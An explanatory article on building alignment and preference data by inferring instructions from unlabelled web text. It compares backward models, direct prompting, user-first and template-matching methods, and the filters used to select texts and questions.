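# Generating Instructions from Unlabelled Web Text to Build Preference Data for Language Models

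## What is alignment data, and why make prompts from web text?

Alignment data are the examples developers use to train a language model to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This training gives it broad knowledge, but a model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, which needs prompts (the questions and tasks a user might type) and responses to them.

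Prompts written by people are expensive to collect. One alternative is to start from ordinary web pages, which are abundant and unlabelled. A language model takes a page, called the source text, and writes a question or task that the page would answer. This step is called instruction inference, and the result is a generated prompt. Developers then collect candidate answers to the prompt and rank them, in some methods with access to the source text.

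Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, illustrate the idea with a post about cooking steak. Its writer prefers a cast-iron pan, saying that grilling gives a great char but a less even crust, and that the oven is only good for finishing the meat after searing. The post answers a question a reader might have: is it best to cook a steak on a grill, in a pan or in an oven? Such posts are user-generated content (UGC), a term that also covers reviews, forum answers and similar text that people publish for other readers.

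### Demonstrations and preferences

The simplest alignment data consists of instructions, each paired with one response. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce the response when given the instruction. For the steak question, the pair would be the question and a good answer about the pan.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this as the first of three steps in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to the roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set for this step. In the second step, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The third step, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to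 those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A ranking of responses can be broken down into preference pairs. Each pair is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

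A reward model extends the judgements to new responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Developers fit the reward model by making the human choices in their data as probable as possible under this formula.

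Once developers have a reward model, they can make preference pairs without asking people to judge the responses. The policy model, the model being trained, writes several responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one $y_l$. Human labour is then needed only for the reward model's training data and the prompts.

### Direct preference optimization

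Reinforcement learning against a reward model is cumbersome, because it involves several models and constant sampling from the policy during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It has the same goal as the reinforcement-learning stage, which is to maximise reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point. The best policy $\pi_r$ for any given reward has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

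$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to estimate in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Let $\rho(x, y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The loss that remains is

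$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \Big( \beta \big( \log \rho(x, y_w) - \log \rho(x, y_l) \big) \Big) \Big]$$

with these symbols:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.
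- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function defined above.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the pan answer and halves that of a rival answer in favour of grilling, the loss for this pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

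The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, which is implicit in the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. The loss uses only the order of the two responses, not how much better the winner is or why it won, so a wrongly ordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### Benchmarks with a language model as judge

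Much of the evidence on such data comes from AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model follows general instructions, using 805 instructions from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Longer answers tend to win, which developers can exploit, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in answer length, then computes what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models, from 0.93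 to 0.98.

The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the length-controlled win rate of one eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model between 23% and 29% just by changing the length that the instructions asked for, so a gap of a few points between two training sets can come from length alone. For scale, the leaderboard in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4 Turbo at 50% by construction, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 35.3%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that several of these studies train further, at 17.1%.

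MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, with 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 scores each answer, and the result is the average score. With so few questions, small differences mean little. Arena-Hard reports a win rate, like AlpacaEval 2. Tan and colleagues describe it as mainly mathematics and coding instructions, and their web data had little on those subjects.

All three scores measure the judge model's preferences, which may differ from people's. When Tan and colleagues had two graduate students choose between pairs of answers, the students' agreement with GPT-4 was 0.725. That is well above chance, but the students and the judge still differed in many cases.

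### Where prompts come from

The most direct source of prompts is the users of an existing system. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, where a recurring notice told them that the company could use their data for training. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information. Contractors had to write the first prompts because people seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, which did not follow them well. The mix of prompts also reflected what those customers wanted, with 45.6% asking the model to generate text and 3.5% asking for classification. A developer without a popular product can't collect prompts this way. *WildFeedback*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, has the same limitation, since it takes both its prompts and its preferences from users' conversations,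 using the feedback they give as they talk to the model.

A second approach uses a model to expand a small stock of material. Self-Instruct, an early example, prompts a model with example instructions to get more. Dong and colleagues object that such methods need both the examples and a more powerful model. Their method, SynPO, replaces the examples with keywords. They take two keywords from each prompt in a seed set, add one irrelevant keyword from another prompt, and train the model to write the original prompt from the three. They then give this generator three keywords at a time from paragraphs of a web corpus, producing 50,000 new prompts per round. To make preference pairs, they train a second copy of the model to improve weak answers. The improved answer becomes the chosen response, and the initial model's answer becomes the rejected one. They use a small scoring model to discard pairs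 in which the two are too close.

Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B. Training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with about 61,000 prompts and GPT-4's judgements of the answers, gave win rates of 21.5% and 22.0% respectively. On Arena-Hard, both models scored highest in the third round and slightly lower in the fourth.

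SynPO depends more on existing alignment data than these figures suggest. Its seed set is 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, and the improver learns to imitate those answers. The keywords also leave out nearly everything in the paragraph they come from, since three words can indicate a topic but contain no information about a good answer.

Inference from documents keeps an existing paragraph as the response and generates an instruction to fit it. A developer either trains a backward model, which predicts an instruction from a response, or prompts an existing model to write the question. Web text is plentiful and easy to select by subject, so a developer who wants prompts about novels can begin with book reviews, as Tan and colleagues did with reviews from Goodreads. But posts can be false or harmful, their writers may not know that developers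 train models on them, and people publish far more opinions about products and politics than worked solutions in mathematics.

### Working backwards, and older web preferences

The idea of inferring the input from the output came from machine translation. A developer who wants a German-to-English system may have few translated texts but a great deal of English. In back-translation, an English-to-German system translates the English sentences into German, and the developer trains the German-to-English system on the resulting pairs. The German input may be clumsy, but the English output, which the system learns to produce, was written by people. Instruction inference similarly pairs a machine-written instruction with a human-written text.

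Working backwards from an answer to an instruction can also be easier. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, observe that even the strongest models of the time often failed to follow instructions with many constraints on length, format and style. It is much easier to recognise which constraints a finished answer already meets. They had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters list such constraints for existing answers, then added them to the instructions. This produced 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each, without requiring a model to write an answer under all of them.

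Researchers took preferences from the web before they took prompts from it. Because human comparisons are expensive, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a training stage for reward models, which they called preference models. This stage, preference model pre-training, came between ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning on human comparisons. It used large public datasets from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where people's judgements were already recorded. For example, Stack Exchange users vote on answers, and Wikipedia's edit history shows which changes other editors marked as vandalism and quickly reverted. With 500 or 5,000 pairs for the final fine-tuning, large models that had gone through the extra stage were clearly more accurate than those that had not.

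That approach works only on sites that keep such a record, and most web text has none. Instruction inference can use the steak post even without votes, rival answers or an edit history.

### From the post to a preference pair

In Tan and colleagues' method, a language model turns the post into the reader's question and checks that the post contains enough information to answer it. The policy model then writes several answers from the question alone. A reward model scores them with access to the post, which is called reference-guided scoring. In the illustration, the highest-scoring answer recommends a cast-iron pan for its sear and even crust, and the rejected answer recommends grilling for the smoky flavour and grill marks.

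The grilling answer is not wrong, and general standards of quality would not favor either answer. The preference comes from the taste of the person who wrote the post. A post by someone who loves grilling could lead to the same question with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

Pairs in the dataset can be harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues reproduce one source text, an article about a workshop on the future of journalism, from which the model generated a question about trends in the media industry and their effect on revenue. The chosen and rejected responses are both numbered lists that cover digital subscriptions, social media, podcasts and artificial intelligence. Neither mentions the Swedish news site or the tablet computers that the article gives as examples, and it is hard to tell from the article why one list should be preferred to the other.

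## How does a model infer an instruction from a text?

Most texts could answer more than one question. Take this invented post from a forum for pet owners:

> We moved our two cats from Leeds to Lyon by train last spring. I had read that sedatives help, but our vet advised against them. Instead we left the carriers open in the living room for a month and fed the cats inside. Both slept most of the way. Next time I'd take the quieter morning train and leave the big litter tray at home, because neither cat used it.

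The post could respond to a question about preparing cats for a journey, a question about sedatives, or a request to write a forum post about moving abroad with pets. Instruction inference means choosing one of these. Developers can train a model on examples of such choices, prompt an existing model to choose, have a model describe who might be asking before it writes the question, or search a large collection of real questions for one that fits the text.

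### Training a backward model

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a backward model to produce the data for Humpback, their instruction-following model. They assumed that some web text would be a good answer to some user's instruction, and that a model can work out what that instruction would be.

Their seed data were 3,200 instructions with answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote both sides of a conversation. They used only the first exchange of each conversation, and only English answers that annotators had ranked best. For the backward model, Li and colleagues reversed the usual supervised fine-tuning, so that the answer $y$ became the input and the instruction $x$ the output. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, followed the same approach and write the loss as

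$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{seed}}} -\log p(x \mid y)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{seed}}$ is the set of human-written pairs. The model writes the instruction one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so $p(x \mid y)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. If the three tokens of a very short instruction have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the whole instruction has a probability of 0.1 and adds 2.3 to the loss. Training raises these probabilities, and the loss falls.

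Bayes' rule gives an idea of what such a model will tend to write:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of the text as an answer to the instruction. The second is how common the instruction is in general, which the model learns largely from the seed pairs. A good backward model therefore gives higher probability to instructions that fit the text and resemble the seed instructions. The seed set shapes the form of these instructions, even though their subjects come from the web.

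Li and colleagues took their text from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. They split the pages into segments, each containing the text under one HTML header, and used simple rules to remove duplicates and low-quality text. The backward model then wrote one candidate instruction for each of 502,000 segments. Both the backward model and the final model started from LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, so no stronger model helped write the instructions.

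Chen and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 3,000 seed pairs from Open Assistant and texts from C4, a cleaned web corpus of about 400 million segments. For an article on travelling safely, with advice such as dressing moderately and packing light, the backward model produced the instruction "Give me some safety tips for my final trips of the summer." The model took the summer from the article's introduction, although the advice applies in any season. The loss doesn't discourage this, because it only rewards predicting the seed instructions, and many instructions share incidental details with their answers.

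The instructions that a backward model generates vary in quality. Li and colleagues found that training on all the candidate pairs did not make a model better at following instructions, however many pairs they added. They blamed both the mixed quality of web text and errors in the generated instructions. The seed instructions averaged 148 characters and the generated ones 352, but the generated instructions in the pairs that their model later rated highest averaged only 115, so many of the lower-rated ones were probably rambling or too detailed.

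Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their source texts often included material unrelated to the inferred instruction, so they trained a second model to rewrite each text as a direct answer. They used ChatGPT to write the 4,000 training examples for this model. ChatGPT sometimes refused, on the grounds that the text did not contain enough information to answer the instruction. Chen and colleagues kept these refusals in the training data so that the rewriting model would also learn to refuse, and then discarded the pairs for which it refused.

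### Asking an existing model

A developer with access to a capable model can skip the training. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model based on GPT-3 that could already follow instructions. The prompt was a short form with no worked examples. It gave the instruction as "X" and the source text as the output, then asked "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" and ended with "X:" for the model to fill in.

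They did this for 10,000 texts from C4 and for the opening paragraphs of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. To vary the style, they wrote three versions of the form, so that half of the generated prompts would be formal instructions, 30% informal messages to a chatbot and 20% search-engine queries. They also added a length hint to 30% of the prompts, such as a request for a certain number of sentences or words, based on the length of the source text. A model trained on these pairs can learn to write to a requested length.

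A generated prompt can fit its source text loosely. In one example, the text is a cheerful paragraph by someone who loves pizza rolls, likes to mix them into macaroni and cheese, and expects to die before 30 as a result. The generated prompt is "Describe your favorite snack food." The paragraph answers that request, but users rarely need an assistant to have a favourite snack, and training on the pair teaches a model to claim one. Another text describes the second round of the African qualifying competition for the 2006 football World Cup. The generated prompt is a request for an explanation of the World Cup qualification process, which is a much wider subject.

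Köksal and colleagues wanted an instruction that would lead a model to write the text itself, or something like it. Tan and colleagues use the source text only to help score the policy model's answers, so they asked for a question that a reader of the post might have.

In their request, they first tell the model to act as a human and generate a question or instruction based on a context, which is the source text. They include an example instruction as a pattern. The text must contain enough information to support a response. The model must write only one question, which must be complete, independent, self-contained, specific and detailed, and must not refer explicitly to the context.

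The example instruction shows the model the form of a user's request. Given only a web page and the word "question", a model can easily produce a school reading-test question or a request for a summary. The example makes a practical question or a writing task more likely. If developers change the example from one source text to the next, the generated prompts will vary more. However, the model may copy the example's subject along with its form.

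The question has to be self-contained because the policy model receives no other text. Suppose the post about the cats produced the question "Was the vet right about the sedatives?" The question doesn't specify the vet, the animals or the advice, so the policy model's answers would be guesses, and ranking them would give little information about what makes a good answer. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, point out this flaw in earlier methods for turning documents into questions and answers, and give the example "What club does Helen like?"

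The ban on mentioning the context addresses a slightly different mistake, where a question contains every fact it needs but still begins with "According to the post above". People who ask chatbots about a document normally paste it into the conversation. A policy model trained on prompts about missing documents could learn to answer as if it had read them.

Even with these conditions, the results are mixed. The question from the journalism article asks about trends "indicated by specific signals". In the article, "signals" is the workshop's term for present-day examples that hint at the future. Someone who reads only the question can't know this, so the question depends on the article without mentioning it.

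In another case, the generated prompt left out nearly every specific detail of its source, a long Goodreads review of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*. The reviewer loved the book, but on a second reading thought that its adverbs and clichés should have kept it from winning the Pulitzer Prize. The prompt is a question about how to evaluate descriptive language and character development in a lengthy novel, and what to consider before recommending it to a book club. It does not name the novel or its author. A reader can easily understand the question without the review, but the reviewer's opinions are only generally relevant to it.

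Tan and colleagues did not need a strong model for this step. By default, they generated the questions with the same model they later trained, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct. When Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger commercial model, wrote and filtered the questions instead, the trained model's length-controlled win rate was 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the default. The win rate measures only the trained model, so the questions may still have differed in quality, but any difference had little effect on the benchmark result.

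### Imagining the user first

A question generated directly from a document tends to be about the document. People usually ask a chatbot about their own problems, and a text may be relevant to a problem without being its subject. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to generate questions of this second kind by adding a step between the text and the instruction. Their dataset, SynthQuestions, contains a million generated prompts.

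They began with human instructions. From seven public datasets, including large collections of chats between users and language models, they gathered 1.92 million conversations. After removing incomplete, non-English and near-duplicate ones, they had about 690,000 and kept only the user's first message from each. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters then checked every instruction against seven criteria:

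- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- relevance to the real world

About 29,000 instructions met all seven, and these became the seed set.

Next, Zhu and colleagues inferred a situation that could have produced each seed instruction. They used the 70-billion-parameter model to extract the instruction's key concepts, searched Google for those concepts, and kept the first result. They then gave the model the instruction and the web page, and it generated a description of who might have written the instruction and why.

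To guide the model, Zhu and colleagues wrote several examples by hand. In one, the web page is a guide to making money in stocks, and the instruction tells the chatbot to act as an investment adviser and turn $100 into as much money as possible, quickly and legally. The imagined user is a high-school student who wants quick money for hobbies. This situation is a plausible guess that connects the page to the instruction. The instruction doesn't mention a student, and the real user may never have seen the page.

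With these examples in hand, they ran the chain forwards on new documents, in three steps:

1. They took a document from a web corpus. Most came from FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web pages. They added documents on mathematics and programming from the Pile and MathPile, two other collections of training text.
2. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters read the document and imagined a user and a motive, with some of the seed situations as examples.
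3. The model took the role of that user and wrote the instruction that such a person would be most likely to give.

In practice the model produced the situation and the instruction in a single response. Before the instruction, it also listed the ability the task would require, the field of knowledge, the kind of output and any details to include from the document. The request was for a practical and complex instruction that would be "challenging for the most capable AI". Like Tan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues wanted instructions that make sense without the source text, but they let the model copy excerpts from the document into the instruction where the task needed them. This allows tasks about a particular piece of code or a table of figures, which are hard to describe in a short question.

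To test whether this grounding helps, Zhu and colleagues also generated 100,000 instructions from examples of human instructions alone. A model trained on those scored just under 11% on AlpacaEval 2, while one trained on 100,000 instructions from the full method scored 15.6%. Because the test removed the document, the user and the motive together, it supports using documents in some form but can't show whether the imagined user adds anything.

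The procedure's main weakness is that the model makes up the user's circumstances and can add figures or constraints that the document does not support. Zhu and colleagues warn that they have not assessed the dataset for hallucination, meaning false or unfounded content that a model presents as fact. The choice of seeds and the wording of the request also push the model towards elaborate tasks, so short, casual questions will be rare.

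### Fitting a real question to the text

In the procedures described so far, a model composes the question. Patel and colleagues instead took most of the wording from people. They collected about 21.5 million real queries from 20 sources, turned them into templates with blanks, and matched the templates to documents.

The largest sources were Stack Exchange, with 10.6 million queries, and question-and-answer posts from Reddit, with 7.5 million. Another 3 million came from GooAQ, a dataset of search-engine questions, and more than a million from logs of chatbot conversations. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common benchmarks, which left about 18 million.

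To make a template, they replaced the specific parts of a query with blanks, each with a short description of what belongs there. A question about the effects of some illness becomes "what effects does (a medical or psychological condition) have?" They first had Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters convert about 50,000 queries, then trained a model with one billion parameters on the results. The smaller model converted all 18 million queries and, for each template, described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the question.

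The next step is to retrieve templates that suit a document. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Patel and colleagues trained one to give a document a list similar to those of the descriptions of suitable templates. They trained it on the 70-billion-parameter model's judgements of whether particular documents and templates were compatible.

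A long document may answer several unrelated questions, and one list of numbers for the whole document would blur them together. The embedding model therefore also produces $K = 5$ local embeddings, each for a different part of the text. For a document of $T$ tokens, the $k$-th local embedding is an average over all tokens, in which the token at position $t$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t - c_k}{\sigma T}\right)^2\right), \qquad c_k = \frac{k}{K+1}\,T, \qquad \sigma = 0.05$$

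The weight is highest at the centre $c_k$ and falls off on both sides. In a document of 1,200 tokens, the five centres are at tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. A token 60 places from a centre has about 61% of the maximum weight. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the position of the text used for retrieval and the position of the answer in the document.

A template is a candidate if its similarity to the document is above a fixed threshold. Patel and colleagues sample from the candidates so that the mix of simple and complex templates resembles that in real chatbot conversations. They then give six templates per document to a three-billion-parameter model that they trained on examples from a larger model. The smaller model fills in the blanks and extracts an answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. To save computation, the model writes only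 the first and last words of a long passage, and a program inserts the rest. The model can also reject a template that doesn't fit.

Patel and colleagues built this system for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, not for preference data. They converted documents into more than a billion instructions with answers and trained models from scratch on these instead of the original text. Each instruction has one answer, so the dataset contains no pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A developer could still use the instructions as prompts and rank a policy model's answers, but Patel and colleagues did not test this.

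In some of the published examples, the instruction fits the document badly. One document is an email from an insulin pump mailing list, in which the writers argue about how often a person with diabetes should floss. The system filled in the template about medical conditions to get "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer covers only gum disease, dry mouth and tooth decay, because the email mentions no other effects. The question sounds natural, but the document can answer only a small part of it.

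Templates with many blanks can also produce awkwardly worded prompts. An article on how doctors should write medical notes matched a template about technical documents. The resulting prompt asks for guidelines for a note that will help a physician "to review the work of the clinical investigation of a medical issue". Every blank has a suitable entry, but a doctor wouldn't phrase the request that way. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complex templates are hard to match and fill, and suggest that larger models might do better.

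The simplest templates seem to match most easily. About half of the generated instructions came from GooAQ and 27% from Reddit. Stack Exchange supplied nearly half of the original queries but accounted for at most 1% of the instructions. Its questions are often long and technical, which would make it hard to find another document that answers them.

### One post through all four procedures

The following prompts are also invented, but they show what each procedure might make of the post about the cats.

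- A backward model, trained on pairs of instructions and helpful answers, might write "Give me some tips for travelling with cats by train."
- With the form that Köksal and colleagues used, an existing model might write "Describe your experience of moving abroad with pets." In the search-engine style, it might write "moving cats abroad by train".
- With the request that Tan and colleagues used, a model might ask "I'm taking two cats on a day-long train journey. Should I ask the vet for sedatives, or is it better to get the cats used to their carriers first?"
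- In the procedure of Zhu and colleagues, the model might first imagine a nurse who has accepted a job in Lyon and is worried about a nervous cat. The instruction could then be "I start work in Lyon in six weeks and will travel from Leeds by train with two cats. One of them panics whenever I close the carrier. Write a week-by-week training plan, a packing list for the day, and a test I can use in week five to decide whether she is ready."
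- In the procedure of Patel and colleagues, the post might match the template "how to prepare (a type of pet) for (a kind of journey)?" and produce "how to prepare cats for a train journey?"

The owner in the post chose carrier training over sedatives and was happy with the result, so the post contains a preference. The question about sedatives and carriers makes this preference relevant because a good answer has to compare the two. Answers to the request for general tips or the filled template could include the preference, but it wouldn't be central. The nurse's instruction is the most lifelike, but the post contains little that would help judge a training plan, apart from the fact that the carriers stood open for a month. An assistant can't honestly answer a request to describe its own experience of moving abroad.

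### Requirements and typical failures

The procedures differ most in how much human-written material they use, and in where they rely on a strong model.

| Procedure | Human-written material besides the source texts | Models involved in writing the prompts | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward model (Li and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | About 3,000 instructions with answers | A base model, fine-tuned on the seed pairs | None |
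| Direct request (Köksal and colleagues) | None | text-davinci-003 | None |
| Direct request (Tan and colleagues) | Example instructions | By default, the model that will later be trained | None |
| User first (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.92 million conversations, reduced to 29,000 instructions | A 70-billion-parameter model for the seed situations, an 8-billion-parameter one for new prompts | Web search for each seed instruction |
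| Template first (Patel and colleagues) | 21.5 million queries | A 70-billion-parameter model for training examples, then models with one and three billion parameters | Search over 18 million templates |

A backward model made the most sense when few open models could follow instructions and developers had to train a base model for the task. Once a developer has a model that follows instructions, a direct request is much easier to set up and change. If the questions are too vague, the developer can rewrite a sentence of the request, whereas a backward model would need new seed data and retraining.

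Zhu et al. and Patel et al. do more work to make their prompts resemble those of real users. Both methods depend on large public collections of questions people have already asked, so they would have little to start from in a language or field with few recorded questions. Directly asking the model for an instruction would still work, provided the model knows the language or field well enough.

The most common fault in the published examples is a mismatch in scope between the prompt and the text. The prompts about diabetes and the World Cup are too broad for their source texts, and the prompt about summer travel is narrower than it needs to be. How much this matters depends on how the text is used. Köksal and colleagues use the text itself as the response, so their model learns to answer a broad question by covering only part of the subject. Zhu and colleagues use the text only to produce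 the instruction. To make preference pairs, they sampled five answers to each instruction from Llama 3 70B and ranked them with a general reward model, so the mismatch did little harm.

A loose fit between an instruction and its source text is more serious for Tan and colleagues, because their reward model uses the source text as a reference when it scores the answers. An answer about diabetes that covered the eyes, kidneys and heart would be better than one about teeth, but with the email about flossing as its reference, the reward model could easily score the one about teeth higher.

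## Which texts and instructions are kept?

Before collecting any answers, developers try to remove mismatches like the one between the diabetes question and the flossing email. They can rate the source text before a model writes a prompt from it, rate the prompt on its own, or check how well the two fit. A language model does nearly all of this work because the sets contain hundreds of thousands of items. People usually look at only a hundred or so to see whether the model's decisions make sense.

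### Rating the source texts

Köksal and colleagues first selected pages from C4 whose addresses had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. This should remove much of the spam, but a popular page may still answer no question well. Many of the remaining pages could have come from a few busy forums, such as those for news. Köksal and colleagues therefore grouped the pages into 10,000 clusters by similarity and kept the page closest to the centre of each.

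Tan and colleagues gave the decision to a model. They took texts from Dolma, an open collection for pre-training, and had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters rate how useful each would be for finding users' questions and writing answers to them. The model first wrote a brief justification and then gave a score from 1 to 5:

- 1: incomplete, vague, off-topic or promotional
- 2: some general ideas, but not enough information for an answer
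- 3: complete and helpful, but generic or superficial
- 4: clear, comprehensive and well organised, with minor faults
- 5: expert, engaging and original

They kept texts that scored 4 or 5. This filters out fragments, advertisements and thin articles. It is much less likely to filter out a false claim in a well-organised post, because the model scores each text using only the text itself. The scale also measures how complete a text is more than whether it expresses a preference. The post about taking two cats to Lyon would probably get a 2 or 3 because it covers a single journey, even though the owner has a definite opinion about sedatives.

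No correct scores exist for such a scale, so Tan and colleagues had four models score 1,000 texts and looked for the judge whose scores correlated best with those of the other three. This was Claude 3 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used the runner-up, Llama 3. The correlations between pairs of models were only 0.25 to 0.49, so the models often disagreed about which texts were good.

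Tan and colleagues then compared the scores with people's judgements. They selected 100 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 2 points and asked annotators which text in each pair better reflected implicit human preferences. Llama 3 agreed with the annotators on 74% of the pairs, and Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, on 54%. Guessing would give about 50%, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

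$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e = 0.5$, Llama 3 scores $(0.74 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.48$, which is moderate agreement, and Mixtral scores 0.08, which is barely above chance.

These pairs were easy cases because their scores differed by more than 2 points. Scores are whole numbers, so each pair compared a text scored 1 with one scored 4 or 5, or a text scored 2 with one scored 5. Even so, the annotators disagreed with Llama 3 on about a quarter of the pairs. The cut-off for keeping a text lies between 3 and 4, and the test included no pairs with scores that close.

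The ratings had little effect on the trained model. Tan and colleagues trained models on preference data from three pools of texts: one not selected by score, one with scores of 2 and 3, and one with scores of 4 and 5. They varied the amount of data from each pool and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2. Results improved considerably with more data, while the quality of the texts made a relatively small difference. They conclude that their method is robust to poor texts. The scores may also be too rough a measure of quality for a difference to appear, especially between texts rated 3 and 4.

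### Can the text answer the question?

Once a model has written a question, Tan and colleagues show the same model the text and the question together and ask it whether the text contains "accurate, comprehensive, profound, creative, and insightful information relevant to the question." The model must answer True or False in a single token, and it always gives the more probable of the two. They discard the question if the answer is False.

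This answerability filter is meant to catch questions that can't be answered from their source. Chen and colleagues trained their rewriting model to produce refusals for the same purpose.

When Tan and colleagues removed the filter, the length-controlled win rate fell from 35.93% to 28.92%, and the model's answers became about a third longer. When they kept the filter but scored the answers without the source texts as references, the win rate was 31.12%. Removing the filter therefore lowered the win rate more than removing the references, whose quality the filter was meant to protect.

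This result is compatible with the small effect of text quality because the source text only helps to rank the answers, so its subject matters more than its style and depth. A clumsy, superficial post about train journeys with cats can still help to rank answers to a question on that subject, while an excellent essay on feline anatomy can't, and may do harm if the reward model scores a practical answer lower for leaving out the anatomy. A misleading reference can even reverse the order of a preference pair. When Tan and colleagues gave the reward model a random text as the reference, the win rate dropped to 16.74%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

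The comparison between the two filters is imperfect because the True/False request covers the quality of the information as well as its relevance. Tan and colleagues probably kept this filter when they compared the three pools. If so, it would have removed some of the worst texts from all of them, and the earlier rating would have made less difference.

The model must also apply the request loosely, since few posts about cooking steak are profound. The article about the future of journalism passed the filter with a question about how new trends might affect media companies' revenue, although near the end its writer admits that nobody at the workshop knew how anyone was going to make money. A single True or False can't show that the article has plenty of relevant information about trends but none that would settle the part about revenue.

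### Does the text make a good answer?

Text has to meet a higher standard when it serves as the response. Köksal and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether each of 100 generated instructions was relevant to its source text. The workers judged 97 of them relevant.

With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%. Köksal and colleagues compare their result with 54% validity for Self-Instruct. The two figures measure different things, because in Self-Instruct a model wrote the outputs as well as the instructions, so more could go wrong.

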